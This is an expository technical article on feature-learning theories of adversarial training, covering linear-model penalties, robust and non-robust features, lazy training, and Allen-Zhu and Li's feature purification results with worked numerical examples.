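# Feature-learning theories of why adversarial training changes a network's representations

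## What does adversarial training change that a penalty might not?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier ordinarily learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures. In adversarial training, an algorithm first alters each picture slightly, in whatever way most worsens the network's answer, and the network then learns from the altered picture with the original label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method fast enough to use, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes it as the de facto approach to training robust models.

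Adversarial training changes a network's internal features as well as its answers, and several theories try to explain why. One suspicion is that training on adversarial examples is an indirect way of keeping the network's weights small or its output smooth. If so, a penalty term in the training objective could do the same job with less computation. The suspicion is very nearly right for linear models, so they are a good place to start once the basic terms are defined.

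### Attacks and the training objective

A classifier takes an input x, a vector of d numbers such as pixel values, and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation that an attacker has chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label. A norm measures the size of δ, and a radius ε caps it: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The usual norms are ℓ₂, the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one network's classification of a photograph with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

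Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst perturbation within the radius. Checking every perturbation is rarely feasible for a large network, so experimenters report accuracy under a specific, named attack, which is always at least as high as robust accuracy.

Most attacks follow a gradient. Take a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network whose output f(x) has the predicted label as its sign. The product y f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The fast gradient method (FGM) treats the margin as a linear function of the input near x and picks the perturbation that lowers this approximation the most:

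ℓ∞ attack: δ = −ε y sign(∇ₓf(x))

ℓ₂ attack: δ = −ε y ∇ₓf(x) / ‖∇ₓf(x)‖₂

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The ℓ∞ version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient for each one, and moves the point back inside the radius whenever a step takes it outside.

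Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the training into one min-max problem. With θ for all the network's weights and L for the loss, it reads:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each training step runs the attack on a batch of examples (the inner maximisation), then holds the perturbed inputs fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights (the outer minimisation). The next step attacks the updated network. PGD is not guaranteed to solve the inner problem, because the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of its input. To see how close it comes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

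### In a linear model the attack becomes a penalty

Without a constant term, logistic regression predicts the sign of w·x and has the loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))). A perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε changes the margin y(w·x) by y(w·δ). It can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖′, where ‖w‖′ is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·u over all vectors u with ‖u‖ₚ ≤ 1. As *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) sets out, the ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total reduction of ε‖w‖₁.

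The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the perturbation that is worst for the margin is also worst for the loss. The inner maximisation therefore has an exact solution:

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of log(1 + exp(−y(w·(x + δ)))) = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖′))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ case, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) treats arbitrary norms and other smooth convex losses that do not increase with the margin. The right-hand side contains no adversarial perturbation, so one can minimise it without constructing adversarial examples.

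Because the penalty sits inside the loss, it weakens as the model becomes more confident. For an ℓ∞ attack, the gradient of the right-hand side with respect to w is s(−yx + ε sign(w)), where s = 1/(1 + exp(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁)). The factor s multiplies both the pull of the data and the pull towards small weights, and it goes to zero as the example gains margin. A penalty λ‖w‖₁ added outside the loss keeps pulling with strength λ however confident the model becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network trained well with adversarial examples of radius 0.25, but an ℓ₁ penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left it stuck above 5% error on the training data.

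A penalty that fades can still determine where training ends up. Feng and Paudice prove this for data that a linear classifier can separate even after every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation. On such data, adversarial training by gradient descent with any constant step size turns w towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin under attack, whereas clean training turns it towards the direction with the largest ordinary margin. With an ℓ₂ attack the two directions are the same, because every w of unit length loses exactly ε of margin. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, count such results against linear models as an explanation of real networks, because ordinary networks would be less fragile if clean training already found the robust direction.

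*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that shows clearly what the ℓ∞ penalty does to a classifier. One coordinate of the input, x₁, equals the label y with probability 0.95. Another d coordinates are each Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.04. A classifier that averages these d coordinates has a margin with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.01, so it almost never errs. Its weights have an ℓ₁ norm of 1, so an attack of radius 0.08 takes 0.08 off every margin, and it then almost always errs. A classifier that reads only x₁ also has an ℓ₁ norm of 1, but its margin is 1 on 95% of inputs, and losing 0.08 does not change its predictions. Tsipras and colleagues proved that clean training of a linear support vector machine gives above 99% clean and below 1% robust accuracy in this setting. Adversarial training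 gives 95% clean and robust accuracy.

Adversarial training has moved the weight from ten thousand coordinates to one. No training method can change a linear model's features, because they are its input coordinates.

### What a hidden layer adds

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x − bᵢ), with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Neuron i compares the input with its weight vector wᵢ and outputs zero unless the match exceeds the threshold bᵢ. Training now changes the wᵢ. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call wᵢ the feature of neuron i. From here on, "feature" alone has this meaning.

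The formula from the linear case does not hold for this network. To first order, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of ∇ₓf(x), and ∇ₓf(x) is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the neurons active at x. The reduction in margin therefore varies from input to input, and a perturbation of moderate size can also switch neurons on or off. In general, no fixed norm of the weights equals this reduction. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that this lets adversarial training remove a "dense mixture" from each neuron's weights, which it cannot do in a linear model. The dense mixture is a small part of the weights spread over nearly all directions of the data.

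Other authors use "feature" for a pattern in the data. In Li and Li's model a feature is a vector planted in patches of the input. Robust features are strong but appear in few patches, and non-robust ones are weak but appear in many. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the more general definition, in which a feature is any function g from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one:

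- g is useful if the average of y g(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
- g is robust if it is useful and the average of the worst case, min over allowed δ of y g(x + δ), is at least some γ > 0.
- g is useful but non-robust if its usefulness ρ is clearly above zero and the worst-case average is negative.

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, x₁ is robust and each weak coordinate is useful but non-robust.

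Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust patterns, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image until a cleanly trained network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a human, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the original test images when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data. A little robust information might have leaked into the random version, so they also chose each new class by a fixed rule from the old one, which made every robust pattern point to a wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%. In a reverse experiment, they built images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and clean training on those images produced a network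 with substantial robust accuracy.

These 2019 results show that non-robust patterns exist and that networks use them. Fragility could also have other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and don't directly use non-robust patterns.

### Networks whose features stay put

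A hidden layer does not guarantee that features change. Let θ₀ be the network's random initial weights and φ(x) the gradient of its output with respect to all the weights at θ₀. For small movements of the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is a linear model in θ, with φ(x) as its fixed list of features. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when the network follows this linear model throughout training. They attribute laziness to the scale of the network's output. If the initial output is zero and a large factor α multiplies the output, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit the data, which is too little to change φ noticeably. They also found that convolutional networks of the kind used in practice performed worse when made to train lazily. In feature learning, by contrast,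 the weights move far enough to change φ.

The inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) measures the similarity of two inputs under the linear model. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The kernel depends on the network's current weights, so in a finite network it changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with suitable scaling, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

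Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use "feature" in another sense. They take the network's features to be the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and sort them into robust and non-robust. An eigenfunction is a function g such that averaging φ(x)·φ(x′) g(x′) over the data points x′ returns λg(x), for some number λ. Under lazy training with squared loss, the error along g shrinks as exp(−λt) over training time t, so the network learns eigenfunctions with large λ first.

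Adversarial training of a lazy network can only reweight its fixed features φ. The dual-norm formula does not carry over, because the output depends on the perturbation δ through φ(x + δ), which is not linear in δ. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for some data, no reweighting of φ achieves meaningful robustness.

Theorems of this kind describe how quantities scale as the dimension d grows. A = O(B) means that, once d is large enough, A is at most a constant times B. A = Ω(B) means that A is at least a constant times B, and A = Θ(B) means both. A = o(B) means that A/B goes to zero, so an accuracy of 1 − o(1) approaches 100%.

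### Two kinds of penalty

A weight penalty makes large weights costly. The common form, weight decay, changes the objective to

L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₂².

An input-gradient penalty makes sensitivity to the input costly, measured at the clean training points:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖′.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) traces the idea to Drucker and Le Cun's "double backpropagation" from 1992. The version with the dual norm comes from *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019). The dual norm appears because, for small ε, the largest loss within ε of x is approximately L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖′. Setting λ = ε therefore gives adversarial training with the attack replaced by its first-order estimate.

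The input-gradient penalty is more similar to adversarial training than weight decay is. In logistic regression it equals ε‖w‖′/(1 + exp(y(w·x))), which shrinks as the margin grows, as the adversarial term does. In a deep network, the penalty resembles adversarial training only when the slope of the loss at x predicts the loss at distance ε.

### The change that needs explaining

Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that the first-layer weights of their adversarially trained digit network looked more localised and easier to interpret. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues found that input gradients looked like noise in networks trained only on clean images, but followed the edges and shapes of the pictured object in adversarially trained networks.

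In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one picture until its activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, a common image network, matched those of another picture. The altered picture came to resemble the target if the network had been adversarially trained, but still looked like the original if it had been cleanly trained. Altering a picture to maximise a single activation produced recognisable patterns with the adversarially trained network and mostly meaningless ones with the other. In 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li used pictures of first-layer weights from AlexNet, an older image network, to illustrate their claim that adversarial training cleans up features the network already has.

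Image-like gradients alone are weak evidence of the cause, because other methods produce them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found them under randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019). *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that penalizing gradients only at clean images gave near state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and that the resulting gradients looked much like those of adversarially trained networks. An input gradient can also look clean when the individual weight vectors do not, because it is a sum over many active neurons, and unwanted parts can cancel in the sum.

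The hidden weights are therefore the better place to look, because the explanations make different predictions about them. If the problem with clean training is that weights grow too large, weight decay should repair the features. If the problem is that the loss is too steep at the training points, an input-gradient penalty should be enough. But the network may need training on inputs a full distance ε from the data, where different neurons switch on, before its features change in the right way. In that case, neither penalty would be enough by itself.

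## Why does ordinary training leave small dense components in its features?

Allen-Zhu and Li answer this question with a proof about one kind of data and one kind of small network. Under their assumptions, clean training gives many hidden neurons an almost ideal weight vector, most of which matches a single pattern in the data. The remainder, the dense mixture, points very slightly towards all the other patterns. It hardly changes the output on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. The proof, posted in 2020 and published in the proceedings of FOCS 2021, follows gradient descent from the random starting weights, so it explains how the mixture gets into the weights as well as how large it becomes.

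### Data with few patterns in each input

The proof assumes that the data follow a sparse coding model, which Microsoft Research, in a plain-language account of the work, describes as widely used for real images and text. Each input has the form

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the d × d matrix M are the dictionary, orthogonal patterns of unit length. The entry zⱼ is the amount of pattern Mⱼ in the input, and ξ is noise. The network receives only x and its label, so it has to learn the dictionary from them.

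Most entries of z are zero. A picture, on this view, combines a few strokes from a very large vocabulary of strokes. The exact assumptions are:

- The entries of z are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative.
- An entry is non-zero with probability of order k/d, so that about k of the d patterns are active in any one input. The number k is large but smaller than √d.
- A non-zero entry usually has a size of about 1/√k. With probability of order 1/d it has size 1, the largest value allowed.
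- The average of zⱼ² is of order 1/d, which gives the signal Mz a length of about 1.

The label is y = sign(w*·z), where w* is a fixed vector whose entries are all roughly the same size. Every pattern that is present therefore contributes to the label, but typically only a little.

The noise can have as large a norm as the signal. It includes Gaussian noise with variance of order 1/d in each coordinate and may include small independent spikes along the dictionary vectors. Along any single dictionary vector, the Gaussian part has size about 1/√d, far below the 1/√k of an active pattern. A classifier that processes one pattern at a time can therefore separate signal from noise.

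### Why a threshold helps

The obvious classifier for these data is the linear one that predicts the sign of (Mw*)·x. Because the dictionary vectors are orthogonal, (Mw*)·x equals w*·z plus a noise term, so without noise the prediction is always right. The classifier's margin is typically of order 1, but w* has d entries of constant size, so Mw* has length of order √d. An ℓ₂ attack of length ε along this vector lowers the margin by about ε√d, and the classifier fails once ε reaches about 1/√d.

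Choosing other weights does not solve the problem. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear model could rely on one robust coordinate that almost always matched the label. No such coordinate exists here because each pattern is missing from nearly every input, so a linear classifier has to put weight on most of the d patterns. An attacker can then use all of those weights on every input, including the weights on absent patterns.

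A threshold removes most of this exposure. Consider the rule

g(x) = Σⱼ w*ⱼ (Mⱼ·x), summed only over those j with |Mⱼ·x| ≥ 1/(2√k).

On a clean input, the sum includes the active patterns and excludes the noise along the others. An attacker can now either alter the k terms already in the sum or push an absent pattern over the threshold. Spreading a perturbation of length ε evenly over the k terms changes each by ε/√k, for a total of about ε√k. Pushing one absent pattern over the threshold takes a perturbation of length about 1/(2√k) and adds only about 1/(2√k) to the output. Neither attack can flip a typical label until ε is of order 1/√k, which is much larger than 1/√d because k is less than √d.

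A network with one hidden layer can come close to this rule. Allen-Zhu and Li use a symmetric version:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x − bᵢ) − ReLU(−wᵢ·x − bᵢ)]

Neuron i outputs zero when wᵢ·x is between −bᵢ and bᵢ, a positive value when it is above bᵢ, and a negative value when it is below −bᵢ. Suppose each wᵢ is a multiple of a single dictionary vector, the multiple has the same sign as the matching entry of w*, and each bᵢ is larger than the noise. Then the network behaves much like g, and its features are called pure. The architecture can therefore represent a robust classifier, but we still need to explain why clean training arrives at different weights.

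### How a neuron comes to match one pattern

Training starts from very small random weights, with more neurons than dictionary vectors. The output weights aᵢ stay fixed at 1. The objective also includes a weight penalty, whose effect is a matter for later. Apart from that, each step of gradient descent adds to wᵢ a small multiple of

the average of s(x) y x over the data, counting only inputs at which neuron i is active.

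A neuron is active when |wᵢ·x| exceeds bᵢ. Ignoring noise, wᵢ grows along a pattern Mⱼ in proportion to the average of s(x) y zⱼ over the inputs that activate the neuron. Here s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))) is the same factor as in logistic regression. It starts close to 1/2 and shrinks as an example's margin grows.

At the start, wᵢ has a random component along every dictionary vector. Most are similar in size, but the largest of a million Gaussian draws, for example, is about five times the typical size. Suppose the largest component of wᵢ lies along Mⱼ and has the same sign as w*ⱼ. On an ordinary input, wᵢ·x is a sum of small terms that mostly cancel, so it stays below the threshold, but the large component pushes it over the threshold on the rare inputs where zⱼ has size 1.

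The neuron is then active mainly on inputs that contain a lot of Mⱼ, where y zⱼ tends to have the same sign as w*ⱼ because a large amount of one pattern often determines the label. Each training step therefore lengthens wᵢ along Mⱼ, which makes the neuron respond more selectively to Mⱼ. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as winning a lottery ticket, after the hypothesis that a few parts of a network with lucky starting weights do most of the learning. If a neuron's large component has the wrong sign, training pushes it in the opposite direction. The network has so many neurons that every dictionary vector has some winners.

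Allen-Zhu and Li also raise the thresholds during training, on a schedule set by hand. The winners' weights grow fast enough to keep up with the thresholds. A winner of Mⱼ is eventually active on nearly all inputs that contain Mⱼ, even in the usual amount of 1/√k, and on few others.

### Where the mixture comes from

A winner of Mⱼ also keeps growing, much more slowly, along every other dictionary vector. A short calculation gives the rate.

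Growth along Mⱼ itself depends on the average of y zⱼ over inputs that activate the neuron. The label y is the sign of the sum w*·z, which has a spread of order 1. If a single active pattern contributes a small amount v to this sum, the label matches the sign of v with probability 1/2 plus a term of order |v|. The mean of y zⱼ over all inputs is therefore of order w*ⱼ times the mean of zⱼ², and this product is of order w*ⱼ/d. Restricting the average to inputs that activate the neuron changes little, because the excluded inputs have zⱼ = 0.

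For another pattern Mₗ, y zₗ has a mean of order w*ₗ/d over all inputs, by the same reasoning. But the neuron is active only when Mⱼ is present, which happens on a fraction k/d of inputs, independently of whether Mₗ is present. The growth along Mₗ is therefore of order (k/d) × (w*ₗ/d), which is smaller than the growth along Mⱼ by a factor of k/d.

The same thing happens for the other d − 1 patterns, and each addition has the sign of w*ₗ. Their sum points along Mw*, the weight vector of the fragile linear classifier, so every winning neuron gains a small multiple of that vector while it learns its own pattern.

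Microsoft Research describes the mixture as highly correlated with the average of a neuron's inputs but barely correlated with any single input. Each pattern agrees with the label slightly more often than not, so its contributions add up over many inputs, and the average of yx points along Mw*. A single input is almost perpendicular to Mw* because it contains only k of the d patterns, with signs that are close to random.

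Clean training leaves the mixture in place because removing it would slightly raise the clean loss. On a clean input, the mixture adds about (k/d)(w*·z) to the sum wᵢ·x. The term w*·z has the same sign as the label, so this moves the output slightly in the correct direction. The mixture does harm only on inputs that are not in the clean training set. Adversarial training adds such inputs, so it can remove the mixture.

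### What the two theorems state

Theorem 5.1 describes the behaviour of the trained network. It assumes the data model above, somewhat more neurons than input dimensions, a training set whose size is a sufficiently large polynomial in d, small random starting weights and a small learning rate. After enough steps of clean training, the following holds with high probability:

- Clean accuracy is 1 − o(1).
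- Robust accuracy is o(1) at an ℓ₂ radius slightly below 1/√k, a radius that a network with pure features could withstand.

Theorem 5.2 describes the features. For many neurons there is a single pattern Mⱼ such that, ignoring signs and some slack in the bounds,

wᵢ ≈ Θ(1) · Mⱼ + Σ Θ(k/d) · Mₗ, summed over all l other than j.

Other neurons have a handful of patterns in place of one, plus a mixture of the same kind.

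The attack on this network adds up many small effects. The mixture consists of about d components of size k/d, so its length is about k/√d. A perturbation of length ε along −yMw* lowers the response of each active neuron by about εk/√d, in the direction of the wrong label every time. About k patterns are active, which gives a total of about εk²/√d. Setting this equal to a margin of 1 gives

ε ≈ √d/k².

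Allen-Zhu and Li prove in an appendix that an attack of about this length succeeds. The attack is shorter than 1/√k, the length that pure features withstand, only if k is greater than about d^(1/3), which the proof requires.

Even unlimited data would not make the mixture smaller, because the averages in the calculation are taken over the whole distribution. A larger training set only makes the estimate of the direction Mw* more accurate. Training for longer does not help either, because the factor s(x) slows the growth of the pure part and the mixture alike, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same. The theorem therefore covers a long range of stopping times after the network has fitted the data.

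In this model, the fragile part is left over from the simplest classifier available, and the network can do better only with the extra complexity of thresholds. By contrast, a common view, as Microsoft Research recounts it, is that networks are fragile because they fit their data in an overly complicated way.

The calculation also explains why attacks transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks with different random starts assign different neurons to each pattern, but their mixtures all point along Mw* because the data determine that direction. A perturbation computed on one network therefore works on the others. This agrees with the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, who had attributed transfer to non-robust patterns in the data that many networks learn. In their terms, the function (Mw*)·x is useful but non-robust. Beyond transfer,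 the model implies that one fixed perturbation for each class would fool the network on nearly every input, whereas attackers usually compute a new perturbation for each real image.

### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate the sizes involved and do not come from Allen-Zhu and Li. They are calculated with every hidden constant set to one and one neuron per dictionary vector, ignoring the rare entries of size 1.

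Let d = 1,000,000 and k = 400. An input contains about 400 of the million patterns, each with magnitude 0.05. With random signs, the sum w*·z has a typical size of √400 × 0.05 = 1. A single active pattern agrees with the label about 52% of the time, and this weak correlation contributes to the mixture.

Each coefficient in the mixture is k/d = 0.0004, which is 2,500 times smaller than the neuron's main coefficient. But there are a million of them, so the mixture has a length of 0.0004 × √1,000,000 = 0.4, compared with 1 for the pure part.

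On a clean input, an active neuron gets 0.05 from its own pattern and about 0.0004 from the mixture. Over the 400 active neurons, the mixture adds up to about 0.16 in favour of the right label, so testing this network on clean data would not reveal a problem.

When the input is perturbed along Mw* by a length ε, each active neuron loses 0.4ε and the whole network loses 160ε. The label flips when ε is about 1/160, or 0.006. Each active neuron has then lost only 0.0025 of its 0.05, so none of them has switched off. Thresholds near 0.025 would also keep the inactive neurons off, but they cannot protect the neurons that are already active.

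Pure features would withstand much larger perturbations. The attacker's best strategy would be to spread the perturbation over the 400 active patterns, which would lower the output by 20ε and flip the label at about ε = 0.05. The linear classifier's output drops by 1,000ε, so its label flips at ε = 0.001.

The network's input gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weights. The pure features contribute a part of length 20, and the mixtures contribute a part of length 160, equal to 0.16 times the linear classifier Mw*. Because the mixtures' part is much longer, a single gradient step, as in the fast gradient method, points almost exactly along Mw*.

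Random noise is far less harmful than the attack. Gaussian noise of length 1 is 160 times longer than the successful perturbation, but its component along Mw* is only about 0.001, and it changes the output by about 0.16 through the mixtures.

The gap between mixed and pure features depends strongly on k. With d still at 1,000,000, where a linear classifier fails at 0.001, the attack lengths are:

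| Active patterns, k | Mixture coefficient, k/d | Attack along Mw*, √d/k² | Limit for pure features, 1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 900 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 | 0.03 |

With 100 active patterns, the mixture gives an attacker no advantage over attacking those patterns directly, but with 900, the network is barely more robust than the linear classifier.

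### How much depends on sparsity

As the table suggests, the theory needs data that are sparse, but not extremely sparse. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), which applies the idea of purification to pre-trained networks, calls sparsity the key assumption. It argues that if all patterns were active in every input, they would all contribute to the adversarial loss together, and separating them into different neurons would bring no benefit. The paper treats the linear rule that connects z to the label as less essential. It suggests, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that purification should also matter for nonlinear labels, because an attacker can exploit a neuron's weights on inactive patterns whatever the rule is.

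Microsoft Research acknowledges that natural images have more structure than sparsity alone, so the unwanted part of a neuron's weights might also have some structure instead of being evenly dense. A finding from CLIP, a model that links images with text, points that way. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found that single CLIP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and that a sparse set of words could describe a neuron's effect. They used the accidental pairings of concepts to generate images that fooled the model. These neurons mix concepts, but their mixtures are not dense in the sense of Theorem 5.2.

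### The orthogonal dictionary and the fixed output weights

The proof assumes that the dictionary vectors are exactly orthogonal, whereas real visual patterns overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the orthogonal case is more informative. If the patterns overlapped, a neuron that learned one of them would also respond to others, so mixed weights would be expected. When the patterns are orthogonal, the mixing must come from training. This is a good reason to study the orthogonal case first, but it doesn't show how much of the mixing in a real network comes from training and how much comes from overlap between the patterns.

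Fixing the output weights at 1 does not limit what the symmetric network can represent. Scaling wᵢ and bᵢ by the same positive number scales the neuron's contribution by that number, and reversing the sign of wᵢ reverses the contribution. Training might still take a different path if the output weights were also learned.

Some evidence on that point comes from a related data model. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) fix the output weights, a setting they describe as widely adopted in this kind of theory. They also report that Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured similar mixing for a network with both layers trained, and saw it in experiments on synthetic data.

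### Thresholds set by hand

The rising thresholds are harder to dismiss. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the schedule as a simplification, but their proof relies on it to stop each neuron from responding to weak matches. In practice, gradient descent would have to find suitable thresholds by itself.

Li and colleagues let gradient descent train the thresholds. In their data, each input is one of k cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. The centres are orthogonal and have length √d. Some clusters carry the label +1 and the others −1, in roughly balanced numbers. They use "feature" to mean a cluster centre, which is a direction in the data. A robust network exists for these data. It gives each cluster its own neuron, with a threshold that filters out the other clusters, and it withstands perturbations of length of order √d.

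Clean training does not find that network. Li and colleagues prove that, from small starting weights and with d at least of order k¹⁰, gradient descent reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy, but the weights of every neuron with a positive output weight end up close to the same multiple of the sum of all the positive centres. The weights of the other neurons end up close to a multiple of the sum of all the negative centres, and the thresholds stay close to zero. An attack of length of order √(d/k) can then subtract a little of every centre in the correct class and add a little of every centre in the other class, which brings robust accuracy almost to zero.

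Clean training therefore mixes patterns even without a hand-set schedule. But the neurons in this setting average their patterns in equal shares, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's neurons have one strong pattern and a faint mixture. The hand-set schedule may well be why one pattern dominates in their neurons, but the data could also be the reason, since each input contains one pattern in the cluster model and hundreds in the sparse coding model.

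Li and colleagues also show that mixing depends on the labels. They trained a network to name each input's cluster instead of giving only the label +1 or −1. They prove that clean training then aligns each neuron with a single centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. They also construct a network with mixed weights that fits the detailed labels almost perfectly but is still fragile, so the robustness depends on which solution gradient descent reaches as well as on the labels.

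The mixture in the sparse coding calculation also depends on the label. Its component along Mₗ is proportional to w*ₗ, so a neuron gains components along other patterns because the label depends on all of them. If the label depended on only a few patterns, the mixture would have fewer components.

Experiments in the same paper agree with the proofs. Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained a small two-layer network on top of an image network they had already trained. With two labels, the weight vectors for one group were about equally aligned with the average representations of all five of its classes. With ten labels, each weight vector was aligned mainly with one class. They also trained whole networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those trained with ten labels had higher accuracy under PGD attacks than those trained with two, even though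 both were scored on the two-class task. The alignment measurements concern the last layers of a network, where the patterns are whole classes, so they provide little evidence about the small dense components that Allen-Zhu and Li predict in individual neurons.

### Only two layers

Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems cover a network with one hidden layer. Microsoft Research calls the findings very provisional and says they could be extended to deeper networks, perhaps with purification at several levels. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* argues that depth need not matter for robustness, because under the sparse coding model a network of any depth is robust if its first layer has pure features.

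That argument starts from a first layer that is already pure and does not describe what clean training does to the layers above. The calculation that gives coefficients of order k/d relies on a fixed dictionary whose patterns appear independently. The inputs to a deeper layer are the outputs of other neurons, which change during training and need not be sparse combinations of orthogonal patterns. For deep image networks, the dense mixture is therefore a hypothesis to test by measuring their weights.

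## How does adversarial training remove the dense components?

The dense mixture barely responds to clean inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li's bounds imply that it responds about √d times as strongly, ignoring logarithmic factors, to a perturbation along Mw* of the same length as a clean input. Adversarial training adds such perturbations to the training data, and the mixture then raises the loss.

### How the gradient turns against the mixture

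Standard training updates a neuron's weights using the average of s(x) y x. Adversarial training replaces x with the perturbed input x + δ in this average, so each step also adds a multiple of the average of yδ.

Along Mw*, the clean input and the perturbation make contributions of opposite sign. Ignoring noise, a clean input contributes |w*·z|, which is about 1 and never negative, and this is why the mixture grew in the first place. A perturbation of length ε along −yMw* contributes −ε‖Mw*‖, or about −ε√d. Once ε exceeds about 1/√d, the perturbation outweighs the clean input and the mixture shrinks. The radius in the ℓ₂ theorem is close to 1/√k, far above this threshold.

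The same comparison explains why the pure part of the weights survives. In the earlier example with a million patterns, 200 of them active, the clean-trained network fails at a radius of 0.025, while pure features remain robust up to about 0.07. The calculations below use ε = 0.04, which lies between these radii. They are rough, like the earlier ones, and weight all training examples equally.

Clean inputs increase a neuron's weights along Mw* by about 0.001 per step, before multiplying by the learning rate, while the attack reduces them by almost 0.04. Along the neuron's own pattern, clean inputs add about 0.004 and the attack removes only about 0.001, because it points mostly along the mixtures. As the mixtures shrink, the attack turns towards the active patterns, but even with no mixture left it would remove only about 0.003. Along the other patterns, the attack continues to outweigh the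 clean inputs even when the mixture has fallen to a hundredth of its original size.

An attack with a radius well above 1/√k would also shrink the pure part. No training method could help much at that radius, because even pure features fail.

### The algorithm and the theorem

Allen-Zhu and Li start from a network that has finished clean training and apply adversarial training only to its hidden weights. The thresholds stay fixed at their values from clean training, and the objective keeps the weight penalty. A little random noise inside each neuron smooths the ReLU, which simplifies the proof. The attack can be any procedure that stays within the radius and whose perturbation does not jump as the input changes. FGM meets these conditions if it returns no perturbation where the input gradient is almost zero.

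Theorem 5.3 describes the outcome. Its simplified statement takes k = d^0.36 and an ℓ₂ radius slightly below 1/√k. The adversarial phase lasts for slightly more than k²/η steps, where η is the learning rate. This is fewer than the roughly d/η steps of clean training before it. With high probability:

- **(a)** The network's accuracy against the attack used in training is 1 − o(1).
- **(b)** If that attack is FGM, accuracy is 1 − o(1) against every perturbation within the same radius.
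- **(c)** The total squared change in the hidden weights, Σᵢ‖wᵢ(after) − wᵢ(before)‖², is an o(1) share of their total squared norm before the adversarial phase.

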